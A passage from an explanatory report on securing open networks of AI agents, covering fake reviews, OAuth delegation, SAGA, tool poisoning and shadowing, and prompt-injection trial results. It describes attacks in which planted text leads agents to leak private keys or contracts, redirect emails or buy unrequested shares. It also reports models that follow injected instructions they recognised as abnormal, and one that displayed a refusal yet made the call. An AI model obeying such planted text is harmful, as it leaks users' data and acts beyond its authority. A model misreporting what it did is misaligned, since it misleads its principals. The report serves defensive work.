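| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

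To find Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's account got its first money and flagged reviewers whose funds led back to the same source. A shared source is circumstantial evidence, because one person or platform can fund accounts for many unrelated people. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, giving them the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like automated reviewing than feedback from customers.

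A separate check also suggests that few reviewers were customers. On Base, only 6.2% of them had ever sent the kind of payment agents typically use there. The rest aren't necessarily fraudulent, because they might have used a free service or paid in some other way.

The registry's only rule against self-promotion stops an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it, but either can get around this by opening another account. At the median price on Base, 200 fake reports would cost a total of 54 cents. The median agent needed only one top rating to raise its average above 90 out of 100.

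The registry also accepts almost any number as a score. One agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. On Base, nearly all of the 764 scores above 100 reported an agent's revenue, so unusual scores aren't always attacks.

The standard includes a warning against averaging everyone's scores, and callers are meant to choose whose feedback to count. At the time of the study, the services meant to help them choose reviewers had not yet appeared. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether any buyer had lost money by relying on a false score.

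### Making false reports expensive

The simplest countermeasure is to charge enough for each report that fake ones cost more than the business they bring in. On Base, the median agent had received 70 cents in payments, about 259 times the cost of changing its score. But a fee high enough to deter cheats could easily exceed the price of a small job, and honest customers would then stop reporting.

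Xiong and colleagues suggest requiring each report to refer to a real payment or a verified task, and perhaps giving more weight to reports backed by larger payments. This would exclude almost all of the feedback they found. But an operator could pay itself from a second account and get the money back, so each false report would cost only the transaction fees. If a marketplace took a 10% commission, faking $1,000 of business would cost $100.

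They also suggest a stake, a deposit that a reviewer loses if someone successfully disputes the report. Somebody has to settle the dispute, which may be easy if an agent failed to reply. But customs might not reject a wrong code until weeks later, and experts can disagree about the right one.

Callers can also weight each report by how far they trust the person who made it. Suppose the freight company gives full weight to reports from businesses it knows, and a combined weight of 2 to a group of 200 unknown accounts with the same source of funds:

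```text
score = (1 + weight of good reports) / (2 + weight of all reports)

90 good and 10 bad, from known businesses   91/102 = 0.89
200 good, from the unknown group             3/4   = 0.75
```

Adding a thousand more accounts to the group wouldn't change its score. *AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar limit to payments between agents. Each agent sets how much trust it extends to others. False identities can extend any amount to one another, but this doesn't increase the total that honest agents extend to their group. An attacker therefore has to deceive honest agents, which is harder than opening accounts.

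Weighting also gives little influence to honest reviewers whom nobody knows. It doesn't help the freight company if none of the businesses it trusts has used codes.example. Using the median score instead of the average would avoid this problem and limit the effect of extreme ratings, but only while most reports are honest. The reviewers whom Xiong and colleagues flagged wrote 41% of the scored feedback on Ethereum, 96% on BNB Smart Chain and 93% on Base, so on the last two chains the median would mostly reflect the suspected Sybils' scores.

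## Granting authority for a single task

Once codes.example has passed the freight company's checks and trials, the company still has to decide what the service may see and do. Some products are hard to classify from a one-line description, so the agent at codes.example (the codes agent) asks to read their data sheets. The company keeps these in the same file store as its price lists and customer contracts. A valid certificate identifies the codes agent to the file store but doesn't specify which files the agent may read.

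The safest option is to grant no authority. If short descriptions are enough, the freight agent can put them in its message, and codes.example doesn't need access to the file store. The codes agent needs permissions when it has to fetch documents itself.

### The confused deputy

The freight agent can open every file in the store. The codes agent can't, but it can ask the freight agent to open one. If it asks for last year's contracts "to confirm the country of origin" and the freight agent complies, codes.example obtains files it had no right to see. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks certain rights gets a program that has those rights to use them on that person's behalf.

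The same thing can happen at codes.example, which holds data sheets for 500 customers. A rival of the freight company might ask the codes agent to reuse the sheets from freight.example's last order. If the agent requests them with codes.example's own password, the storage service returns them because the request comes from a legitimate program. The service could refuse if the request also identified the customer it was for and the service checked that customer's rights as well as the agent's.

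Delegation supplies this information. A person grants part of their authority to an agent, which may pass part of it on, and each service checks what the requester may do under those grants. This reduces the confusion but doesn't eliminate it. An agent with access only to 40 data sheets can still be tricked into misusing them, but not into opening the contracts.

### A delegated call with OAuth

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use OAuth and other existing standards for this purpose. Suppose a clerk at the freight company asks the freight agent to classify the 40 products. The clerk is now the user, and the agent needs some of the clerk's access.

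The agent works out which files it needs and sends the clerk's browser to the company's authorization server. The clerk logs in there, so the agent never sees the clerk's password, and then approves or refuses the request. If the clerk approves, the server returns a short code through the browser, and the agent exchanges the code for an access token. The agent has to prove its own identity in this exchange, so an eavesdropper who copies the code can't use it.

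In simplified form, the token might contain:

```text
user       clerk 17
client     the freight agent
audience   files.freight.example
scope      read data sheets, read prices
products   the 40 in this declaration
expires    12:00
key        fingerprint of the freight agent's public key
```

The scope limits what the agent may do, and the audience is the only service that should accept the token. The last line ties the token to a key that the agent must prove it holds, as with WIMSE's credentials.

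Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the token to the language model, because injected text could lead the model to reveal it. Instead, the software around the model keeps the token and attaches it to requests. This prevents the token from being stolen, but a deceived model can still misuse it.

If the freight agent forwarded its token when bringing in the codes agent, codes.example would also get access to prices. Kasselman and colleagues call it an anti-pattern for a tool to forward a token it received from an agent. Under OAuth's token exchange, the recipient instead presents the token it received to the authorization server and gets a new one for the next service. The new token can have a narrower scope and expire earlier.

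In the simplest arrangement, the freight company's authorization server issues every token in the chain, because the files belong to the company. codes.example doesn't have to register with that server beforehand. It can publish a description of itself at a web address, and the server can fetch the description when the first request arrives. The company still has to write a rule about which unknown agents may receive a token.

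Getting a token is harder when the next service has its own authorization server. The agent gets a signed grant from its current authorization server and presents it to the second one, which issues the token. The second server has to accept the first server's signature, so agents and services with no prior relationship face the same obstacle as with SPIFFE.

### Narrowing the chain

Suppose the codes agent starts a sub-agent to classify six chemicals. The sub-agent's authority now depends on three grants. Through carelessness or because someone has hijacked it, the codes agent tries to give away more than it has:

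| Grant | Actions | Products | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk to freight agent | Read data sheets, read prices | The 40 in the declaration | 12:00 |
| Freight agent to codes agent | Read data sheets | The 40 in the declaration | 10:30 |
| Codes agent to sub-agent | Read data sheets, edit data sheets | Six chemicals from the 40, and two other products | 11:00 |
| What the sub-agent may actually do | Read data sheets | The six chemicals | 10:30 |

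The last row contains only what all three grants allow, and it takes the earliest expiry time:

```text
authority = grant 1 ∩ grant 2 ∩ grant 3
expiry    = min(12:00, 10:30, 11:00) = 10:30
```

The clerk's own rights set the outer limit. If the clerk can't read prices, the freight agent can't acquire that right from the clerk.

OAuth's existing tokens don't record all of this. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, point out that the standard "act" field names each agent in a chain but omits the limits that applied at each step. The authorization server also writes the field without confirmation from the delegating agent. Liu and colleagues propose adding an ordered list of grants. In the version at the IETF, each entry can include the limits and the delegating agent's signature.

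Another IETF draft describes an Agent Delegation Chain, which links each grant to its parent with a cryptographic commitment so that a service can check the chain without contacting the issuer. The check fails if a grant adds permissions, makes the chain longer than a set limit, or expires later than its parent. The sub-agent's grant would fail because it adds editing, two products and half an hour.

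An offline check is fast, but it won't show that the clerk withdrew consent five minutes ago. The draft therefore lets services check a status list, as callers do for NANDA's credentials. A service can also ask the authorization server about each token, which gives a current answer but adds a network request. Short expiry times reduce the harm if a service does neither.

Expiry also doesn't take back information that has been shared. The codes agent loses access to the file store at 10:30, but codes.example can keep any data sheet it has already copied.

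### Binding each request

A valid token shows what its holder may do in general. The receiving agent also has to know that the caller made this particular request, for this recipient, just now. Xu (2026), in *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper*, describes a network in which the caller signs each request together with the details that identify it. For the freight agent's first request, the signed details would be:

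```text
caller      the freight agent's identifier
target      the codes agent's identifier
method      POST
path        /classify
body hash   hash of the 40 descriptions
time        10:02:15
nonce       a number the caller uses only once
```

The codes agent verifies the signature and the caller's credentials, and confirms that the message names it as the target. It hashes the message it received and compares the result with the signed hash. It then checks that the timestamp is recent and that it hasn't seen the nonce before. If it rejects anything older than five minutes, it can delete each nonce soon after that limit passes instead of storing it forever.

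A signature protects only the details it covers. Kasselman and colleagues warn of this problem with HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing web requests. If a signature covers only the path and query, an intermediary could change the method and turn a read request into a delete request.

Each check on the tokens and the requests prevents a different abuse:

| Missing check | What becomes possible |
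|---|---|
| Permissions against earlier grants | The sub-agent edits data sheets, which the freight company never allowed codes.example to do. |
| Expiry against earlier grants | The sub-agent keeps reading until 11:00, half an hour after the codes agent's access ended. |
| Length of the chain | The sub-agent passes its access to an agent at a third company. |
| Audience | codes.example takes a token meant for its own service and uses it at the company's file store. |
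| Possession of the key | Anyone who finds the token in an error log can use it until it expires. |
| Target | codes.example forwards the signed request to another service, which treats it as an order from the freight company. |
| Body hash | A program that relays the request adds products, and the signature still matches. |
| Nonce | Someone resends a paid request a minute later, and the freight company pays twice. |
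| Time | Someone resends an old request after the codes agent has deleted its nonce. |

The request checks don't determine whether the caller is allowed to do what it asks. Xu places signed requests at the second of three levels above basic registration. The third adds limited delegation, among other things. He leaves prompt injection to other controls. His performance tests measured how quickly the network registers and publishes agents, not whether the request check withstands attack. Three example applications passed 21 offline consistency checks, but Xu says these don't show that the applications work live.

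### Unfinished standards

The IETF has no finished standard for the whole chain. According to the IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), the OAuth working group's June 2026 charter covers agents that act for users. In an individual draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, Xue (2026) tries to combine the OAuth extensions for policies, evidence of consent, longer chains and identity across organisations. By September, the WIMSE group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues as a basis for its work.

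Zou and colleagues doubt that OAuth is a suitable foundation. They argue that it assumes a person authorises an application, whereas two agents may both be short-lived programs that need to verify each other. Kasselman and colleagues answer part of this objection. In their scheme, an agent can obtain a token for itself without a user, another agent can check that token as any service would, and both can present certificates when they connect.

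The two also differ on where to put the limits. In Zou and colleagues' InterSAGE, the developer, the operator and the registry each sign limits into the agent's credentials, and later stages can only narrow them. A mistake in a company's access policy therefore can't give an agent more than its credentials allow. Kasselman and colleagues leave the form of the policy to each organisation. This fits existing systems more easily but protects less against such a mistake.

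### SAGA

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, built a working system for controlling which agents may contact one another. A central service called the Provider registers people after an outside identity service has verified them, and these people then register their agents. Each agent's owner writes a contact policy that says who may call the agent and how many one-time keys each caller can have. The policy for the codes agent might include these rules:

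```text
caller                                 one-time keys
ops@freight.example:customs_agent      15
*@freight.example:customs_agent        10
*@freight.example:*                     5
```

The most specific matching rule applies, so the customs agent registered by ops@freight.example gets 15 keys. A caller that matches no rule gets none. This works well for known partners, but the operator of codes.example can't list customers it has never met. To accept strangers, it would need a very broad rule, and it would then rely mainly on the identity check and the limit on keys for protection.

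To make a call, the freight agent asks the Provider for the codes agent's details. The Provider checks the policy, subtracts one from the freight agent's remaining keys, and returns the codes agent's address, its certificates and a one-time key. The freight agent verifies the owner's signatures on these details, then connects directly to the codes agent.

The two agents then compute a shared secret by a method called Diffie-Hellman. Each combines its own private number with the other's public number, and both get the same result. With numbers far too small for real use, the calculation looks like this:

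```text
public numbers known to everyone: 5 and 23

freight agent   private 7    public 5^7 mod 23 = 17
one-time key    private 3    public 5^3 mod 23 = 10

freight agent computes   10^7 mod 23 = 14
codes agent computes     17^3 mod 23 = 14
```

"Mod 23" means the remainder after division by 23. An eavesdropper sees 17 and 10 but couldn't compute the shared secret from them if the numbers were of realistic size. The codes agent encrypts an access token with a key derived from the secret. The token contains an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the freight agent's public key. The freight agent attaches the token to each request, and neither agent contacts the Provider again until the token runs out.

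The owner can calculate the maximum number of requests a caller could make before the owner has to renew its keys. With 15 keys and tokens good for 10 requests each, the maximum is 150. But the token doesn't list permitted actions or files, and the contact policy protects only the agent that receives a call. SAGA could stop the codes agent from contacting the freight agent uninvited, but it wouldn't stop the freight agent from attaching a customer contract to its own request. The file store would still need separate permissions.

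Syros and colleagues tried eight attacks on their system, and it blocked seven. The blocked attackers tried to connect without a certificate, without a key or token, with an expired or used-up token, with another agent's signature, and with a token issued to someone else. They also tried to contact an agent whose policy excluded them, and to register copies of themselves without a human. In the eighth, a malicious agent used its own valid token. The system accepted the token, as designed, and could only limit how long and how often the agent used it.

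The seven successes show that the software enforces its own rules, but not how much harm an approved agent can do within its limit. Syros and colleagues leave prompt injection to other defences. The check for stolen tokens also fails if an agent deliberately shares its private keys along with the token, because the recipient can then act as that agent.

SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each of three test tasks, with the agents in Asia and Europe and the Provider in the western United States. The language models took most of the time, so the added delay was just under 0.6% of the total for an expense report and a smaller share for scheduling a meeting or writing a blog post.

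An owner can reduce the delay further by letting each token cover more requests. Suppose a visit to the Provider takes 0.165 seconds and the freight agent has to send 100 requests:

```text
total delay = 0.165 s × (requests / token limit, rounded up)

limit 1      0.165 × 100 = 16.5 s
limit 10     0.165 × 10  = 1.65 s
limit 100    0.165 × 1   = 0.165 s
```

The highest limit is fastest, but a hijacked agent could then send 100 requests before the Provider had another chance to refuse it.

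### If the provider is compromised

SAGA relies on the Provider to follow its rules, although it tolerates a Provider that snoops on who is talking to whom. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tests what happens when an attacker controls part of the Provider. Oprea and Nita-Rotaru also worked on SAGA.

They carried out 16 attacks. Four allowed contact that a policy prohibited, and five blocked contact that a policy allowed. Others copied private data or skipped the identity check for a new user, so that nobody could trace the user's agents to a person. A compromised Provider could also falsely confirm that it had deactivated a rogue agent, giving an owner who relied on that confirmation no reason to look further.

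Laws and colleagues compared three defences:

| Defence | Requests handled, compared with ordinary SAGA | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several copies of the Provider must agree on each decision | About 1% | A single malicious copy can still leak private data |
| The hosting company compares requests with changes in the database | About 95% | It detects an attack only after it has begun |
| Users send test requests with known correct answers | About 85% | A Provider that recognises the tests can behave well during them |

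The first defence needs four copies of the database to tolerate one malicious copy. Its throughput is very low, but the delay for a single call may be acceptable. In a simulated worldwide deployment, the overhead was 2.45 seconds instead of 0.32, while the models took 8 to 34 seconds. A payment agent could probably work with this delay, and Laws and colleagues suggest reserving the resource-intensive protection for such sensitive agents.

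For the test requests, they calculate the average time to detection. If users send *m* tests every *d* seconds, and the Provider misbehaves on a share *a* of requests, then:

```text
average time = d / (1 − (1 − a)^m)

d = 15, m = 4, a = 30%     20 seconds
d = 15, m = 4, a = 1%      381 seconds
```

This assumes that every test reveals any misbehaviour it encounters and that the Provider treats testers like everyone else. An attacker who wants only the freight company's data has no reason to interfere with other users' requests, so their tests would never detect the attack. The freight company would have to run its own tests or rely on the hosting company's monitoring, which covers all traffic. Monitoring caught every attack in the trial, but the malicious Provider attacked users indiscriminately.

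Spreading users across several independent Providers would limit the damage from a break-in at any one of them. Syros and colleagues say their design could support this, but nobody has yet designed the rules for how the Providers would work together.

### From a task to a list of permissions

All these systems need somebody to decide which permissions a task requires. An instruction such as "Get our products through customs" doesn't specify which files to open, and the agent may discover halfway through that it needs a chemical safety report. The agent can't finish if its permissions are too narrow, but granting broad ones brings back the confused deputy problem. Kasselman and colleagues expect the agent to translate its task into permissions before it asks for access, but they treat the method as out of scope for their draft.

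*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes granting authority to an agent through three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, the second describes the agent, and the third, a delegation token signed by the user, states what the agent may do and until when. A service can learn the agent's limitations from the second token. For instance, a medical portal could see that an agent reads only text and ask a doctor to watch a patient's video.

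South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "classify these products", from limits on resources, such as "read this folder". They recommend enforcing limits on resources, because ordinary software can check them exactly and they still hold when someone deceives the model. But these limits can't control what the agent uses a resource for. For example, an agent allowed to read data sheets to find customs codes can also use them to write a sales pitch for a competitor.

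South and colleagues propose that the clerk state the limits in ordinary language to make them easier to write. The clerk might write, "Use the data sheets for this declaration, but nothing about prices." A language model turns this into exact rules, which the clerk corrects and approves. South and colleagues haven't tested how accurately models do this. If the model grants access to a folder that also holds price lists, the clerk has to notice the mistake.

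The agent could instead ask the clerk whenever it needs another file. If it asked separately for each of the 40 products, the clerk might soon approve requests without reading them, which South and colleagues call prompt fatigue. Consent can then protect less than a fixed rule would, because an attacker only has to place a harmful request among many routine ones.

Their compromise is to allow routine access by rule, forbid some access outright and ask a person about anything in between. Kasselman and colleagues add that the authorization server has to record the person's decision and issue the permission, so clicking "yes" in the agent's own window isn't enough. The server can send a notification to the clerk's phone, but the existing standard for this doesn't fit mid-task confirmations very well.

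For the customs job, the clerk could approve one rule at the start that lets a chosen classifier read the data sheets in the current declaration for 30 minutes. The file store would refuse any request for contracts, and the server would refer a request for a safety report to the clerk. The clerk would then see perhaps one or two requests during the job, few enough to read each one.

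## Harmful content from a verified agent

By this stage codes.example has passed every check the freight company made. Its certificate matches the log, its registry entry is current, its skill contained nothing harmful, and it classified 300 trial products correctly. The codes agent has a token that lets it read 40 data sheets and nothing else. It now returns a signed reply with 40 codes, but the code for product 17 is wrong, and a note at the end claims that customs needs last year's contracts for two of the chemicals.

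The signature on this reply is valid, but the reply already contained the wrong code and the false note when codes.example signed it. The signature therefore protects them from alteration, like the rest of the reply.

The operator may be honest. An intruder could have changed the program behind the address. Or an attacker could have planted the request for contracts on a web page that the codes agent read to look up a tariff ruling, and the agent could have copied the request into its answer. In either case, the operator's keys, domain and registry entry would still be valid.

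### Tool poisoning and tool shadowing

In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the model in a tool's description or reply. Li and Gao illustrate it with a tool that adds two numbers, whose description tells the model to read a private key file first and copy the contents into an extra field. The agent opens the file with its own file-reading tool and sends the contents to the attacker along with the two numbers. A scan of the tool's code might find nothing wrong, because the code only has to receive what the agent sends.

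A false error message can have the same effect. The tool is designed to fail and report that a required field is missing, and the model looks for a value to fill it. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), a set of test attacks on MCP, also includes replies that pose as messages from the user and replies that direct the agent to a second, harmful tool. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes a similar weakness in A2A systems that insert an unknown agent's card into the model's prompt without separating it from the instructions.

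In tool shadowing, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another. This is possible because the model reads the descriptions of all its tools together. Suppose the codes.example tool's description includes a false notice that the customs office has a new email address. The freight agent might then send its declaration to that address with the company's own email tool. It can do this without calling the codes.example tool, so a record of calls to that tool would show nothing unusual.

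### Trials on 2025 models

Li and Gao tried these attacks on Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop, which are hosts, or applications that connect a model to MCP servers. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Desktop supported only the Claude model, which left ten pairs of host and model. The poisoning attacks had three targets: the host's built-in tools, private information such as the user's earlier messages, and tools from other servers. Li and Gao ran each attack five times on each pair.

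Success rates for individual pairs ranged from 0% to 100%. Averaging them over the hosts and the three targets gives:

| Model | Instructions in the description | Instructions in a false error message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 96% |

Gemini's displayed reasoning showed that it could recognise the instructions as abnormal, but it still followed them. In the shadowing trials, a description changed the recipient of an email in most settings on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call and sometimes displayed a refusal but made the call anyway. Every host except Cline hid the details by default, so the user saw only a confirmation that the email had been sent.

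Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. An attack that works in all five could have a true success rate as low as 55%, by the calculation used earlier for trial products. Li and Gao present the trials as evidence that the attacks are feasible, not as estimates of how often they succeed.

### Results on newer models

Newer models don't reliably resist poisoned descriptions. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), the five most capable models carried out the harmful instruction in over 89% of cases. Some weaker models didn't carry it out only because they couldn't follow an instruction with several steps. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) found lower rates. In one of its attacks, which combined a plausible tool name with a warning that skipping the tool would cause errors later, three models called the malicious tool in 55%, 50% and 12% of trials. The agents still completed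 about 83% of their tasks, so many users would have seen a normal result.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, compared the same harmful instruction in different places. They counted only runs in which the agent had actually read it. For GPT-5.4 on programming jobs, three of the seven instructions gave these success rates:

| Where the instruction was | List every file | Copy the system's account file | Delete the account file |
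|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own request | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| A tool description | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| The project's README (its introductory guide) | 86% | 17% | 0% |
| A code file | 19% | 2% | 0% |
| A data file | 30% | 5% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 obeyed these instructions about as often when they were in a tool description as when they were in the user's request, and much less often when they were in a data file. An agent is therefore at greater risk when it adds a stranger's tool to its list than when it reads a stranger's data file.

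Guo and colleagues also tested eight models on instructions in files, messages, web pages and similar material. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed them at most 2.6% of the time in any of the three kinds of work. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed them 67% of the time in programming jobs. These rates cover material the agent reads during a job, not tool descriptions, so the low ones don't contradict *When the Manual Lies*.

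These rates also come from one fixed text, but an attacker can revise a text until it works. *IterInject* (2026) automated this and raised success from near zero to between 33% and 90% on four models. Guo and colleagues trained a small model to write attacks against GPT-4o, then used those attacks on GPT-5.4. The attacks succeeded 33% of the time across 30 test cases, while three standard attack texts in the same places never worked.

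A persistent attacker has a fair chance of succeeding even when the success rate per attempt is low. At GPT-5.6's rate on programming jobs, which was 0.6%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent.

### Whether models trust other agents more

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether the source of a request affects whether a model obeys it. They used three routes to give 18 models instructions to install malware. When the instructions came directly from the user, 17 models ran the malware at least once. When the instructions were hidden in a document that the agent looked up, 15 did. When one agent read the document and passed the instructions to a second agent that could run commands, all 18 models ran the malware.

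Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. The experiment only partly supports this. The second agent's only job was to carry out the instructions it received, so it may have obeyed because of its role rather than because another agent was asking. The difference between 15 and 18 also comes from just three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models.

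The scoring hides differences in how often each model obeyed. Each model had up to 18 chances, from six versions of the prompt with up to three runs each, and a single success counted as vulnerable:

```text
chance of at least one success in 18 runs = 1 − (1 − p)^18

p = 10%    85%
p = 50%    almost 100%
```

A model that obeyed other agents 10% of the time would therefore usually get the same label as one that always obeyed.

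*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) later tested attacks on a system of six agents and found lower rates. Instructions sent from one agent to another succeeded 31% of the time. Instructions that a compromised agent hid in its output, the closest match to the reply from codes.example, succeeded 36% of the time. Instructions in replies from ordinary web services succeeded 44% of the time, so these agents showed no special weakness to messages from other agents.

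Lupinacci and colleagues also tested whether an agent obeys the agent that called it, which is closer to the risk codes.example faces from its customers than to the risk the freight agent faces from a reply. All their models date from July 2025 or earlier, and Guo and colleagues didn't test messages between agents. The evidence shows that agents can pass harmful instructions to one another, but not that current models generally trust agents more than they trust users or web pages.

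### A hostile agent in a long conversation

In most of these tests, the attacker gets one chance to plant a text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition with 41 scenarios, which limited the attacker and the agent to a single turn each. A remote agent can get more than one chance, because A2A lets it pause a task and ask the caller for further input.

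In October 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated an attack that used this feature. A user's financial assistant asked a malicious research assistant for news about AI companies. Before delivering the news, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and its earlier conversation with the user.

In another run, the research assistant sent extra "processing requirements" along with the job, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user hadn't asked for. The user still received the news summary. The developer's view showed the exchanges between the two agents, but an ordinary chat window probably would not have.

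Unit 42 calls this attack agent session smuggling and attributes it to misplaced trust between agents, not to a flaw in A2A. It published two demonstrations but no success rates, and it had seen no real attacks of this kind. The attack is still a plausible risk for the freight company. The codes agent could ask what a chemical is made of, then what it is used for, then who buys it. The first two questions help classify the chemical, and the third might seem to help as well.

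Wibowo and Polyzos warn that a harmful record stored in an agent's long-term memory can influence later jobs. If the freight agent saves a note that customs requires contracts for chemicals, it may try to attach contracts to next month's order, long after the codes agent's token has expired.

### Keeping outside text from acting as instructions

The most direct defence is to keep the stranger's free text away from the model. The freight company can have an ordinary program read the reply and accept only what fits a fixed format:

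```text
product    a number from 1 to 40, each exactly once
code       ten digits, found in the current tariff list

discard everything else
```

The note about contracts never reaches the model, and ten digits from a list can't contain a sentence. The format has to be this strict because a "comments" field that the model could read would let the note through.

The program also discards useful comments, such as a warning that a product needs an import licence. The codes agent can't ask what a chemical is made of unless the company has provided a form for that question. This defence therefore suits a narrow job like classification better than open-ended research, where the company needs the text itself.

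When the model has to read free text, the company's software can record where each piece of information came from. The software might accept a code from codes.example's text but never let that text determine an email's recipient or trigger the opening of a file. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) proposes levels of trust based on origin, with a downloaded project's documentation below the user's instructions. It also acknowledges that an agent that distrusts documentation becomes less useful, because developers intend agents to follow it.

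These labels are hard to maintain inside a language model. Once the model has read the reply, anything it writes may reflect that reply, so a cautious system has to treat all of the model's later output as untrusted. After a few calls to unknown agents, the agent might not be allowed to do much without help.

The company can avoid some of this by dividing the work between two agents. One talks to codes.example and has only the 40 descriptions. The other can open the company's files but never reads outside text, and it receives only the table of codes. If the first agent is deceived, it has no contracts to leak. This goes further than narrow permissions because the agent with access to secrets is not exposed to strangers.

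The division fails if the two agents can write freely to each other. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* points out that filters on outside input never inspect messages between a system's own agents. The first agent could pass the request for contracts to the second, so messages between them have to follow the same strict format.

For actions that the company can't undo, such as a payment or a customs declaration, a person can confirm the details first. Unit 42 recommends asking for confirmation through a channel that the model can't influence. The request should show the recipient and attachments taken directly from the actual call. If the agent summarized the call instead, an employee could approve an email to "customs" without seeing that the address had changed.

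People overlook problems even when they have the information needed to spot them. *Are You Sure?* (2026) attributes this partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output and check it too little. An agent's fluent, confident manner adds to the effect.

Unit 42 also suggests comparing each message from the remote agent with the original request and ending the conversation if it drifts off topic. It gives no measurements of how many attacks this would stop or how many honest conversations it would interrupt. Even if the check wrongly flagged only 5% of honest messages, each independently, it would end 64% of honest conversations that would otherwise run to 20 messages. A more lenient check would interrupt fewer jobs, but it might also let through the question about who buys the chemical.

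*AgentVisor* (2026) proposes a defence against prompt injection that assumes an attacker can alter what an agent reads but not the tools it uses. This assumption may not hold when the tool is an unknown agent, because the attacker may be the one running it.

### What zero trust can judge

Wibowo and Polyzos argue that an open network of agents requires zero-trust infrastructure. Their case is strongest if the company checks every action as well as every connection. If the freight agent believes the note and tries to open last year's contracts, the file store blocks the request because the permissions for this job don't include contracts. This check doesn't depend on interpreting the note or recognising an attack, so the note's wording makes no difference. A rule that restricts email to known addresses would stop the shadowing attack in the same way.

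But permissions don't control what an agent does with a file it is allowed to read. The freight agent could copy a secret formula from a data sheet into an answer about what a chemical is made of. Whether that answer reveals too much depends on the question, the job and the company's interests.

The company could tighten the rules, for example by letting the agent send only a product's material, weight and use. This would block the formula, but the approach works only if someone knows in advance which details a classifier needs. The company could also have another language model judge each message, but an attacker could tune text to pass it, as they could with the models that screen tool descriptions.

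Applying zero trust to every action limits what an attacker gains when a model follows planted instructions, and does so more reliably than training the model to detect them. But it doesn't show whether an answer is true or whether a permitted action serves the user.

The wrong code for product 17 shows the gap most clearly, because it can do harm without a planted instruction. The code has ten digits, appears in the tariff list and comes from the agent the company chose. The freight agent has permission to file it, and an employee who isn't a customs expert would probably approve it.

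Only a check on the answer itself can find this error. Hiding products with known codes in the order would help expose a service that makes many mistakes, but it would not reveal a single wrong code among the real products. The company could send the same 40 descriptions to a second classification service and have an expert review any disagreements. If each service gets 5% of codes wrong and their errors are independent, they will give the same wrong code for a product at most 0.25% of the time. If both use the same language model, their errors are unlikely to be independent, and they could agree on a wrong code more often.

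## Tracing an action to someone responsible

Suppose the freight company files its declaration with the wrong code for product 17, and six weeks later customs demands unpaid duty and a penalty. The mistake could have come from codes.example, from a sub-agent it started, or from the freight agent, which may have entered the right code in the wrong row. By then the agent copies that did the work have probably shut down, and codes.example may have changed its model.

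According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), investigators need to determine which system was responsible and under whose authority it acted. The freight company also needs to know which version of the agent was running, what instructions it had, and who can pay for the damage or stop the agent from doing it again.

### A record that answers these questions

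An entry in the log at codes.example could look like this:

```text
job            declaration 4471
entry          codes-9013, follows freight-2207
time           5 October 2026, 10:04:31
agent          codes.example, version 1.0.0, copy 318
instructions   hash 51be...
authority      clerk 17 -> freight agent -> codes agent
limits         read data sheets for the 40 products, until 10:30
received       hash of the description of product 17
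returned       hash of the code for product 17
operator       Example Codes Ltd, incidents@codes.example
signature      made with the operator's private key
```

The job number lets investigators collect the entries for one job from different companies' logs. The copy number lets the operator stop copy 318 without stopping the others. Codes.example can't tell who "Clerk 17" is, but the freight company can look up the person. The hash of the instructions lets an auditor confirm which text the agent was using, if the operator kept the text.

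Hashes also keep the product data out of the log. A plain hash of a customs code would not hide the code, because anyone could hash every code in the tariff list and look for a match. The software therefore has to add a random number to each code before hashing it, and keep that number for a later investigation.

The log should also include refused requests. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a commercial gateway that records the requests it allows and refuses, with the policy behind each decision. If the freight agent had tried to open last year's contracts, a logged refusal would show that the rule worked and give the company an early reason to read the reply that prompted the attempt.

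A log can show where a mistake happened without showing why. If the code was already wrong when codes.example returned it, the freight agent didn't cause the error by miscopying it. Investigators may still be unable to find out why the classifier chose that code, because a language model can answer the same question differently when they repeat the job.

### Comparing both sides' records

An operator's own log is weak evidence in the operator's favour. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, point out that an agent that records itself can't, on its own, give outsiders proof that nobody can later deny. The freight company should therefore keep a log as well. If each side signs the messages it sends and stores the signed messages it receives, most later changes show up:

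| After the complaint | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| codes.example changes the code in its log. | The freight company has the original reply, with codes.example's signature. |
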